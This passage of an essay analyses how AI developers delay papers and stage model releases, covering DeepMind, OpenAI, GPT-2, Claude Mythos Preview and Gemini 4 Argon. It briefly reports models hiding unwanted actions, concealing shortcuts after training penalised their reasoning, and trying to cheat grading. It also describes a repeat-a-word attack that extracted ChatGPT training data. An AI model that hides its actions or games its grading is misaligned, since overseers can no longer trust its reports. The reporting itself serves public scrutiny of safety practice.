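The institute also worries that reviewers could suppress work by marginalised researchers by exaggerating its dangers, or that people with a financial interest in a model could use safety as a pretext for hiding its faults. It proposes an appeals process and a public list of every rejected paper with the reasons. Such a list would expose unfair reviewers, but also show attackers which papers reviewers considered most dangerous. The institute also suggests recording rejections by subfield, institution and the authors' backgrounds. Published totals would help outsiders look for bias without identifying the papers, but outsiders could not use them to check whether a particular rejection was justified.

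## Research publishing rules at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In April 2025, seven current and former scientists at Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, told the Financial Times that it had become harder to publish AI research there. They described tougher vetting and more bureaucracy, according to Ars Technica's *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research* (2025), a reprint of the newspaper's article.

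### Google DeepMind's embargo

Under the new rules, "strategic" papers about generative AI had to wait six months before publication. Researchers also often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, according to the article quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

One current Google DeepMind researcher could not imagine the company releasing "the transformer papers" today. Google researchers described the transformer, a neural network design, in 2017, and OpenAI later used it to build the GPT models behind ChatGPT, so Google has seen a competitor benefit from its open research. A former researcher complained that the company now cared "more about product and less about getting research results out." Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* also reports this remark.

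Google DeepMind restricted publication partly to protect its inventions. Three former researchers said it was also very reluctant to share papers that made Gemini look worse than other models. Some papers were never published, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

Google DeepMind also held back work on the weaknesses of OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. One employee told the Financial Times that the company had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like a hostile tit-for-tat. A person close to Google DeepMind replied that it does not block papers on security flaws, but publishes them under a responsible disclosure policy, which requires researchers to give the affected company a chance to fix a flaw before describing it publicly.

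Google DeepMind had followed that procedure before. In 2023 its researchers and several university colleagues found that they could make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data by asking it to repeat a single word forever. They told OpenAI in August, waited 90 days and published in November. This supports Google DeepMind's account of its general practice, but it doesn't show what happened to the paper the employee described. If Google DeepMind was waiting for OpenAI to fix the flaw, that paper should have appeared after the fix, but an outsider would need to know which paper it was to check.

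The company's side also told the newspaper that Google DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year, and that clearer guidance spared researchers from working on papers that would never get approval. Both points may be true, but readers can't tell from the number of published papers what went unpublished, and researchers who know what reviewers will reject may never write those papers.

*DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025) reports criticism from Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a Norwegian company that builds AI for scientists. She doubted that Google DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The embargo applied to strategic work on generative AI, so it would not necessarily have stopped a biology paper. But she had some reason to worry, because the company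 withheld the code for AlphaFold 3 for six months after publishing the system in 2024.

Fortune (2025) reported that Google had also released Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring without a model card, a document that describes a model and how its developer tested it, in apparent violation of promises to governments. Google had made the promises in public, so anyone could notice that the document was missing. People outside the company had no such way to notice missing research papers, and seven insiders had to reveal that pattern.

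### The economists at OpenAI

OpenAI faced a similar complaint about its economic research later that year. Zeff's *OpenAI has become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms*, published by WIRED in December 2025, cited four people close to the situation in reporting that the company had become hesitant to publish work on AI's negative effects. At least two members of its economic research team had left, including Tom Cunningham, who resigned in September. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm," according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

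Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems, according to a summary in Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. His reason was that OpenAI should lead responsibly and take responsibility for what its technology does.

Staff could read this in two ways. Suppose an economist at OpenAI finds that companies using ChatGPT hire a tenth fewer junior accountants. If Kwon meant only that OpenAI should do more than publish, she can release her paper immediately while colleagues work on a retraining scheme. If he meant that bad news should come with a remedy, she may have to wait years for the scheme. Because only unfavourable results need a remedy, the second reading would delay them much more than favourable ones.

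OpenAI answered that its economists still publish rigorous analysis useful to policymakers. It had also hired a chief economist and widened the team's research to cover AI's benefits and effects on society, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. This doesn't answer the complaint, since a team can publish excellent papers while leaving out unwelcome ones. But the complaint is hard to assess, because four anonymous sources can show that people on or near the team were unhappy, but not how many papers OpenAI held back or whether some of those papers were weak.

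### Mathematical results in 2026

Outsiders know far more about how OpenAI publishes mathematics. In August 2026 it released ten results that an unreleased model had produced, along with some rules. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that attribution should reflect how a result came about, so people should not claim to have written a proof that an AI system generated. OpenAI's staff helped prepare the papers and took responsibility for their correctness. Howlett's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that week that some mathematicians objected to how OpenAI had treated earlier work.

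On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a newer model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. The company had not yet published the solutions. It had approached several leading mathematicians about an advisory board, but they chose to set up an independent group of nine, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. One member, Hairer (2026), explains in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements.

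AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which followed, recommends that companies publish significant results as soon as possible, in archives that no AI company controls. It also recommends that companies cite earlier ideas, disclose the prompts and the cost, and help fund work to understand the results, without directing that work. AGMAI would prefer companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use.

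OpenAI accepted some of this advice. On 6 October it released solutions or partial solutions to 372 problems out of about 4,000 it had given the model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that 42 per cent came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten, and it had kept testing unreleased models on open problems. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2026) objected in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that OpenAI had not explained its procedure. A body called the Association for Human Mathematics objected to the release itself, complaining that mathematicians had not asked for the work. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) thought that complaint deserved the mockery it received, although he wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he wants mathematicians to keep pressing AI companies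 to behave better.

OpenAI tried a different method on 26 October, when it announced three more discoveries. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it describes the AI-written papers as "raw research data" that people still have to turn into scientific understanding. It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds," who would organise groups to study the results and advise on their release. Their advice differed by field:

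| Discovery | What OpenAI released that day | Who would work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which also settles how little room a needle needs to turn in every direction | The AI-written proof | Researchers organising themselves |
| Computer science: a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that some puzzles have no solution much faster than trying every possibility | The AI-written paper | An outside group that OpenAI sets up |
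| Physics: a proof that certain theories of particles and forces exist mathematically, including one for the force that binds atomic nuclei | Neither the paper nor the Lean proof | An outside group that decides how to publish |

OpenAI also said it does not seek academic credit for its internal models' discoveries, and admitted that choosing the first experts "creates asymmetry of information." Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet’s 3 More Math and Science Results*, quotes both statements and reports that the physics group wanted to write up the result itself before releasing the AI-written material.

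The Verge interviewed researchers about the plan, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026) retells the interviews in Chinese. Most of the researchers liked that OpenAI had consulted outsiders, but thought it should let everyone check a result once it announces it. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, disliked OpenAI choosing who could take part. He asked why it could not release the proof immediately and also have a group of experts explain it.

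AGMAI had warned against giving selected people early access the day before the announcement. It argued that this creates unequal access and needless delay, and lets the company benefit from the reputations of the people it selects. After the announcement, it urged OpenAI to release the physics paper and its Lean proof immediately. OpenAI had attributed the delay to completing the Lean proof, but it also said the proof was finished. The physicists may still have wanted time to write a clear paper, but Karch's suggestion would have given them that time without withholding the proof from everyone else.

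A few days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we should not be sitting on a major fundamental science discovery," as TechRadar's *Sam Altman defends OpenAI’s science blitz* reports. Taken literally, that rule would have required OpenAI to release the physics result too. Because OpenAI had published its reasons for withholding that result, AGMAI could point out that one of them no longer applied. Nobody outside the company could do the same for the economists' papers, since OpenAI did not publish its reasons, if any, for holding them back.

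### Security, commercial advantage and reputation

A company may withhold research because it would help someone cause harm, help a competitor, or make the company look bad. These motives are easy to confuse. Suppose a company's researchers find a phrase that makes its chatbot reveal private data but doesn't work on rival chatbots. Their paper would help attackers, give competitors clues about how the company trains its models, and embarrass the company. The company could truthfully cite security even if it was more worried about embarrassment.

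The motives for delaying a paper differ in when the delay should end. A security concern about a flaw should largely disappear once the company fixes it. A commercial concern lasts until rivals have the method or the company has earned what it can from its lead. An embarrassing result can stay embarrassing for as long as people use the model. The motives also affect who can see the paper in the meantime. A company worried about attackers can show it to people who might help fix the flaw, and one worried about competitors can show it to an academic who promises to keep it secret. A company worried about its reputation would rather not show it to anyone.

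Google DeepMind's embargo is most consistent with a commercial motive, because it lasts six months whether or not a flaw has been fixed and applies to "strategic" papers rather than dangerous ones. The reported reluctance to criticise Gemini looks more like concern for reputation, although bad results can also reduce sales. The difference matters to the public because customers who aren't told about a weakness have a false idea of what they are buying, while withholding a method mainly slows other researchers. Trade secret law is also a poor justification for hiding how a public model performs, since anyone with access to the model can run the same test.

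Outsiders are less able to replicate research like that of OpenAI's economists. If a study relies on private records of how people use ChatGPT, no university can repeat it without OpenAI's help. The public would therefore lose more if OpenAI withheld such findings than if Google DeepMind withheld Gemini's test scores.

OpenAI's delay of the physics proof fits none of the three motives. The company said it wanted to give people an account they could understand, and a good paper does take time. It may also have wanted to avoid the kind of criticism it received earlier in October, when many mathematicians felt overwhelmed. There is no sign that it hoped to hide the result, which it had just announced publicly.

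OpenAI's openness about mathematics is weak evidence of how it treats unwelcome findings, because a proof of a famous conjecture is good publicity for the model that found it. AGMAI asked companies not to use mathematical results as marketing, and the programmer Simon Willison suspected that OpenAI had seen an earlier result, in September, as a chance to show off its latest model. A paper showing that the same model puts people out of work would be a much better test of Altman's rule.

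### Counting the delayed papers

AGMAI recommends that a company releasing many results at once also explain how it chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty its models failed to solve. This shows the overall pattern without revealing every case. From OpenAI's October figures, for example, readers can work out that the model made publishable progress on about 9 per cent of its problems without reading the 3,600 or so failed attempts.

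A company could report on its publication decisions in a similar way. The scheme below is an illustration with invented numbers, and goes beyond what AGMAI proposed. Suppose a laboratory's researchers submit 400 papers for pre-publication review in a year, and the laboratory publishes this table:

| Reason for delay | Published criterion | Who decides | Longest delay | Papers delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
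| Security | The paper would help someone exploit a flaw that nobody has fixed | Head of security | 90 days | 12 |
| Commercial advantage | The paper describes a method the laboratory has not made public | Head of product | Six months | 45 |
| Reputation | The laboratory does not accept this reason | Nobody | None | 0 |

Outsiders can check part of the first row. If the 12 security papers describe flaws in other companies' products, the laboratory should have warned those companies, and they can say whether it did. If they remember only three warnings, the head of security should explain the discrepancy. Flaws in the laboratory's own models are harder to check because no other company would have received a warning.

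The zero in the last row proves little, because an honest laboratory would report it and so would one that called every embarrassing paper commercially sensitive. To tell them apart, the laboratory would also need to publish how many of the delayed papers were unfavourable to its own model. Suppose 60 of the 400 papers compared its public model with a rival's, and that before the review began, the authors recorded which model did better. The laboratory's model won in 40 papers and lost in 20. For commercial reasons, the head of product delayed 2 of the 40 favourable papers and 9 of the 20 unfavourable ones.

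That is 5 per cent of the favourable papers and 45 per cent of the unfavourable ones. If the results had made no difference to the decisions, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about once in 2,500 years of such reports. The delays also look odd under the published criterion, because a test of two public models will rarely describe a secret method. Perhaps the unfavourable papers explained the losses by describing how the laboratory trains its model, which would be a legitimate commercial reason for delay. The head of product could say so, and an auditor could read those nine papers to check. Journalists would know whom to ask and what to ask about without seeing the papers.

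Companies may reply that even these totals would help competitors. A sudden rise in commercial delays could suggest a breakthrough, and a small laboratory with a single research team would reveal more than a large one. These risks are a good reason not to break the numbers down by subject, but not a strong reason to publish nothing. If the laboratory released its report on 1 July of the following year, every six-month delay would already have ended, and rivals could read the papers. They might learn how many papers it had delayed but would have to guess which ones.

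If exact numbers would reveal too much, a laboratory could give ranges. Google does something similar when it reports how many national security letters (secret US government demands for information about users) it has received. In the example, "fewer than five" of the 40 favourable papers and "five to ten" of the 20 unfavourable ones would still suggest a problem, though less clearly. Ranges would hide too much if the laboratory had delayed only a handful of papers.

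The more serious weakness is that the counts include only submitted papers. Researchers who expect a refusal may choose another subject, and managers can discourage a project long before there is a paper to review. If OpenAI's economists had abandoned work on job losses for either reason, a table of delayed papers would show nothing unusual. Medical researchers partly address a similar problem by registering clinical trials before starting them, so that others can notice when results fail to appear. An AI company could likewise record its projects at the start and report how many it stopped and why, although a manager could still talk a researcher out of a project before she recorded it.

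## Withholding a model and giving reasons

A company can shelve a research paper without outsiders ever hearing of it, but it can less easily hide a model it has already announced. OpenAI (GPT-2, 2019), Anthropic (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) and Google (Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026) have each announced a model, at first withheld full public access, and explained why.

The value of an explanation depends partly on whether the company stated its criteria before it made the decision. Suppose a company announces in January that it will withhold any model that solves more than half the problems in a hacking test. In April its new model solves 60 per cent. If the company releases the model anyway, everyone can see that it broke its own rule. A company that had announced no criteria could release the model and point to a lower score on a different test. It could also withhold the model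 for commercial reasons and cite the hacking test score as the reason. The reasons it gave might be true, and outsiders might be able to check them, but nobody could show that it had broken a rule.

### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 is a language model that continues whatever text a user gives it. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) describes how it turned a two-sentence prompt about unicorns in the Andes into a nine-paragraph news article. AI researchers normally shared their models at the time, but in February 2019 OpenAI released only the smallest of GPT-2's four versions and withheld the training code and key parts of the data.

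The larger versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 have more weights and write more convincingly than the smaller ones. According to the company's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI feared that people might use the larger versions to produce fake news, impersonate others in email, or automate abusive posts on social media. It therefore chose a *staged release*, in which a developer makes a model available in steps and uses the time between them to look for misuse. OpenAI released the four versions over nine months.

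| Release in 2019 | Weights | Credibility of the model's text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, one of four partners that studied the larger versions for OpenAI. In an earlier Cornell study, 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 articles from a larger number, as a propagandist would. OpenAI wrote in August that findings like these made it more cautious about releasing language models.

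A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on four ideologies: white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. The resulting models could write propaganda for each. The University of Oregon studied GPT-2's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after further training.

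OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text. In August it had estimated that a usable detector would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate. The difference greatly affects the number of false positives. Suppose a website has a million posts, of which GPT-2 wrote 10,000. A detector that is right 95 per cent of the time about both human and GPT-2 posts would correctly flag 9,500 of GPT-2's posts, but would also wrongly flag 49,500 written by people. At 99.9 per cent, it would correctly flag 9,990 and wrongly flag 990.

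### Why OpenAI released the full model

In August OpenAI said that its partners' research, how people used the 774-million-parameter version, and conversations with researchers and policymakers would influence its final decision. It planned to release the full model within a few months but said that a partner's finding or malicious use could change the plan. OpenAI published these criteria about three months before applying them, but it did not say how much misuse would be enough to stop the release.

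The criteria for the first stage were much vaguer. OpenAI warned in its 2018 Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. Readers of the Charter would not have been surprised when OpenAI withheld a model, but they could not have predicted which model or on what grounds.

When OpenAI released the full version in November, it said it was more inclined to publish because readers found the model's text only slightly more credible than the August version's. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. Other developers had released larger models since August, but OpenAI kept to its original schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release. It added that publishing the model would help people trying to detect its output.

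The credibility argument makes sense for the November decision on its own, because anyone who wanted to fake news could already download the 774-million-parameter version. The credibility score rose by 0.19 between the August and November versions, after rising by 0.65 between the May and August ones. But as a general method, comparing each version only with the one before lets a company justify releasing a model of any strength, as long as the steps are small enough.

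The lack of observed misuse is also weak evidence, since OpenAI had just found that machine-written text was hard to detect. The company admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. Its detector was much less accurate than the company had called for in August, which counted against release. OpenAI published the detector too, although it knew that this would help people evade it.

### Grover, AI21 Labs and Connor Leahy

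Other developers followed OpenAI's example. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a similar model that can write and detect fake news articles. They held back its largest version at first, partly because of OpenAI's argument. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, released only a 345-million-weight version of its text generator, explaining that this was "equivalent in size to the publicly released versions of Grover and GPT-2."

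AI21 Labs acted much like the cautious company in Askell and colleagues' cooperation game, which holds back as long as it believes its rivals are doing so. But AI21 Labs' reason for withholding depended on what its rivals had already published, so once OpenAI released a larger model, AI21 Labs could have done the same without contradicting itself.

Connor Leahy, whom Crootof describes as a "curious hacker," set out to reproduce the full version of GPT-2 by himself and planned to publish the result. He then decided to withhold it to help establish a norm of responsible release. He had no contract with OpenAI and no rival product to protect.

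Not everyone in the field maintained that restraint. In August 2019, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model, the same size as the full GPT-2. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and if even one of them published its model, it would not protect anyone for the others to withhold theirs. OpenAI found these conversations difficult because they involved speaking frankly about proprietary systems and because it was often unclear whom to contact at another organisation.

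### Whether OpenAI exaggerated the danger

Some critics accused OpenAI of fear-mongering and of exaggerating the danger to get attention. Others thought it had betrayed its mission and suggested renaming it "ClosedAI."

OpenAI had partly answered its critics in advance. In its February announcement, it called the decision to withhold GPT-2 an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and argued that researchers would eventually have to settle how to publish risky work. This argument is hard to refute because it would hold even if GPT-2 were harmless, but that also means it could justify withholding almost any model. It is fairer to judge the decision by OpenAI's specific fears about misuse. Its partners showed that GPT-2 could write convincing news and extremist propaganda, but nobody showed that people were using it to do so on a large scale.

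In *Claude Mythos* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-2 had turned out to be harmless but that the concern had been highly reasonable at the time. That seems fair for the initial decision, which OpenAI made with little evidence. It is a weaker defence of the later stages, when OpenAI had more evidence and still relied heavily on the value of setting an example.

Crootof's answer to the critics is more about secrecy than danger. She accepts that a company might overstate a risk to justify withholding something for selfish reasons, but argues that if it explains what the model can do and why it is withholding it, others can judge whether the risk is credible and publicly criticise the company if it isn't. In this case the critics were unusually well placed to judge the risk, because they could download the smaller versions and a determined student could try to build the largest.

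### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not make it generally available, mainly because of the model's skill at hacking. In Anthropic's tests, it could, without human help, find and exploit *zero-day vulnerabilities* (flaws a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. This ability could help defenders repair software or help attackers break into it.

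Anthropic gave the model to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. The company's *System Card* (2026) describes them as organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, and the terms of access limited their use of the model to cybersecurity work. One partner was Amazon Web Services, which runs computing services for many other companies. Choosing such organisations makes sense, because a repair to a widely used program protects everyone who uses it. But thousands of organisations fit the description, so a company left out could not have learned from it why Anthropic had chosen a competitor.

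Anthropic published a great deal of evidence about a model that most people could not use. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says the model's system card is 244 pages long and is the first Anthropic has published for a model it was not selling. The card reports results on several hacking tests, including one based on the Firefox browser. Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model for dangers such as hacking and loss of human control.

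The card includes unflattering facts that a company seeking only publicity for a powerful product would have had little reason to print. On rare occasions, Anthropic's models had taken actions they clearly should not have, and in even rarer cases they seemed to hide them. Late in their evaluations, staff had also found mistakes that might have led them to underestimate what the models could do.

Anthropic withheld descriptions of most of the flaws. In a technical post accompanying the card, it said that more than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unrepaired, so describing them would have helped attackers. It published cryptographic hashes for some of them, a method the Partnership on AI had suggested for delayed papers. Until Anthropic publishes the descriptions, outsiders cannot check most of its evidence.

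### A decision outside the company's own framework

Anthropic already had a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, whose third version it adopted in February 2026. A footnote in the system card says that the decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements." The assessment of the model under the policy focuses on chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, and AI that dramatically speeds up research. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk from these sources remained low.

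A reader of the policy in March therefore could not have predicted that Anthropic would withhold its best model in April. The policy did require Anthropic to explain publicly how a significantly more capable model changed its earlier assessment, and Anthropic did so. But the decision to withhold the model rested on reasons that Anthropic gave at the same time.

Anthropic gave up sales that its own rules would have allowed, so rivals could reasonably treat the decision as better evidence of caution than further written promises. But a model too dangerous to sell can also impress customers and investors, as OpenAI's critics had said of GPT-2, and this benefit weakens the evidence.

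The drawback is that Anthropic could end the restriction at any time without breaking a rule. In the card's explanation of the decision, the company wrote that it was developing the "necessary safeguards" for its next generally available models, but it did not specify there how well those safeguards would have to work.

Anthropic's experience also shows why criteria are difficult to write in advance. The new model scored close to the maximum on many of the company's most objective tests, so the results no longer showed how capable it was. Staff had to rely more on trends and on the impressions of colleagues who had used it. If a company had promised in January to withhold any model that scored above 50 per cent on such a test, the rule might have applied to three models in a row, with nothing to distinguish the dangerous one. Such a company could still have stated in advance who would decide,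 what evidence they would consider and how soon they would publish their reasons.

### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Epoch AI thought it was unclear how much the model improved the finding of flaws in practice.

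Finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it are separate skills, because exploiting it requires making the program go wrong in a way that serves the attacker. Anthropic cited both skills in its reasons for withholding the model, and the review supports the claim about exploitation, which matters most for an attack. Mowshowitz went beyond the evidence when he wrote that a public release would have given attackers ways into "essentially all the software on Earth."

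The result is less encouraging for Project Glasswing. Defenders mainly need to find flaws so that they can repair them, and if the model was not much better at this than earlier ones, the partners gained less from their early access. Working attacks would still have helped them decide which of many suspected flaws to repair first. Epoch AI also had to rely on public evidence, which didn't include most of the flaws Anthropic had found. It may become less doubtful about the model's ability to find flaws as companies repair them and Anthropic publishes the descriptions.

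The danger also depends on who the attackers are. Two months before the announcement, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) had advised developers to state their assumptions about attackers, including the skills, tools and resources that an attack requires. It distinguishes novices from advanced groups that can persist for months. A model that is good at exploiting flaws could make a novice dangerous, but it would mainly save time for an advanced group that could already do the work. To challenge Anthropic's decision, a reader would need to know which kind of attacker the company was most worried about.

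If progress had continued at the earlier rate, the best models would have reached the same level of exploitation in about November 2026. The restriction could therefore give defenders a few extra months at most, unless other developers also withheld their models.

### The general release in June

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that anyone could use. Mythos Preview stayed restricted. According to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

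The new safeguards were consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that such safeguards were what was missing. Most people could not use the model at all in April, but with the safeguards in place in June, they could use it for most things except requests that Anthropic considered risky. Outsiders could now test the restrictions by sending requests, and security staff whose legitimate questions went to the weaker model could give examples when they complained.

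On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it allowed them back on 1 July, as Lawfare recounted in an October analysis. Anthropic had explained its decision to release the models, but the government did not have to accept its reasons and, unlike critics, could force a withdrawal.

The government could do this because customers reach these models over the internet and Anthropic can cut them off. OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2 from everyone who had downloaded it. A mistaken release of a hosted model is therefore easier to undo, but only while the company keeps the weights secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and that someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

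### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and at first gave it only to vetted cybersecurity experts, to keep hackers from misusing it. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the company's chief AI architect, wrote that "safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach," according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google also voluntarily gave the US government early access. A day earlier, its chief executive had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in which technology companies pledged to police the risks of their own systems.

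The first users came through Google's Fairwind Program, which the company had already described in public. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the program as being for a trusted group of Google Cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services as examples of high-priority defenders. So before Google announced this model, people knew roughly who would get a dangerous one first. Because the program includes cloud customers, early access also benefited some of Google's paying customers.

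Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reports that these defenders could use their early copy without the model's usual restrictions, while Google designed the ordinary version to refuse help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. As evidence of the model's skill, Google cited a critical flaw that Argon had found in software that hospitals use around the world. If Google names the software once it is safe to do so, the software's maintainers can say whether the flaw was as serious as Google claimed.

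Paid users of Google's API and subscribers to its AI Ultra plan were to get access next, but Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, found no date for a general launch. Paying users are easier to identify and ban, even though paying doesn't make them trustworthy, so there is a safety argument for this order as well as an obvious commercial one.

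Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, understood that access would widen once Google was convinced that the model was robust enough. Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, after a wait of 13 days, compared with nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 and nine months for GPT-2's staged release. Thirteen days is enough time to try a model and report problems with it, but it gives a hospital little time to repair its software, since hospitals must test an update before installing it on equipment that patients depend on.

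Google kept some restrictions. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list a second version, Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive, beside the ordinary one. The name suggests that this version refuses fewer requests about security. Google thus ended up with an arrangement similar to Anthropic's, in which the public can use the model but not all of its hacking ability.

### Google's safety account and its earlier criteria

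Google published its explanation of Argon's safety on the day of the general release. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts in its tasks, but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61 per cent less often. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, so it had not become more honest.

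Other developers can learn from this mistake, and Google gained little by admitting it. Dragan and Popa also report that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases it tried to cheat its grading during training. These results concern whether people can supervise the model, but they don't address Google's reason for restricting access, which was that a hacker might misuse it.

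The longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) addresses that reason more directly. It covers cybersecurity, independent external testing and access for trusted users, and assesses the model against Google DeepMind's safety framework.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* gave Google an advantage over the other two companies on advance criteria. It sets capability levels for cyber misuse and describes measures for deploying models that may reach them. Google DeepMind (2025) published the third version in September 2025 and updated it in April 2026, more than five months before it announced Argon. A reader can therefore compare the October report with a document that Google wrote before it knew Argon's final results. Anthropic's footnote rules out that comparison for its decision to withhold Mythos Preview.

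The framework still leaves much to Google's judgement. Google runs most of the tests and decides whether the results show that a model has reached a capability level. It justified the first stage by saying that powerful models need a phased release, a reason much broader than a capability level that would fit almost any new model. Nobody outside the company could have told on 12 October whether the model had become robust enough.

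The timing made objections even harder. People who read Dragan and Popa's account on 13 October could criticise the release but could no longer influence it. By contrast, OpenAI published its partners' early results in August 2019 and released the full GPT-2 in November, which gave critics more than two months to object. Some laws now require developers to publish their frameworks, but this does not help much if the results of applying a framework appear only on the day of release.

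### Who could contest the decisions

Critics could test OpenAI's claims about GPT-2 without its permission, by studying the smaller versions or building a large one. A student could not build a model like Mythos Preview or Argon. During the restricted period, direct evidence came from the developer and the people it had chosen to let in, who had reason to stay on good terms with it. Suppose a security firm with early access finds that the new model is no better at spotting flaws than the old one. Publishing this would undermine the developer's reason for withholding the model, and the firm might worry about being left out of the next programme.

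*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" that would decide, instead of the developer, who gets early access to a model. Auditors could then report unflattering results without fearing that the developer would deny them access, and the board could include people a company might overlook, such as unpaid maintainers of free software. OpenAI had taken a smaller step in this direction in 2019, when it published the legal agreement under which it shared GPT-2.

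A board would also have to keep the model from leaking, which becomes harder with every additional tester. Crootof leaves open whether researchers, their employers, an independent board or a government should make such decisions, and suggests that different kinds of harm may need different bodies. A board of security specialists could have judged the fears about Mythos Preview well, but might have had little expertise to judge those about fake news in 2019.

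Speed is another difficulty. If a restriction lasts only 13 days, a board that starts choosing testers on the day of the announcement will barely have finished before the model is public, so it would need access earlier. A willing developer can arrange this, as Google did when it gave the US government early access to Argon.

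## Publishing a hazardous finding in tiers

In *tiered access*, authors publish their main finding to everyone but give hazardous details only to people who have passed a check. Microsoft researchers and their partners did this with a 2025 paper. The paper is public, but anyone who wants the most sensitive data behind it must apply to a non-profit organisation in Geneva. Anthropic and Google vetted the first users of their restricted models themselves, whereas Microsoft left the vetting to this outside organisation.

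*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reported that AI tools could disguise dangerous proteins from the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders. The researchers also worked with the software's makers to fix it.

### Who heard first

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found the weakness in autumn 2023. Horvitz says in a Microsoft podcast that they showed a draft to a few trusted contacts, some in government. A biosecurity official at the White House science office called the weakness the first zero-day in AI and biosecurity. Two large DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, tested their own screening software and confirmed the problem.

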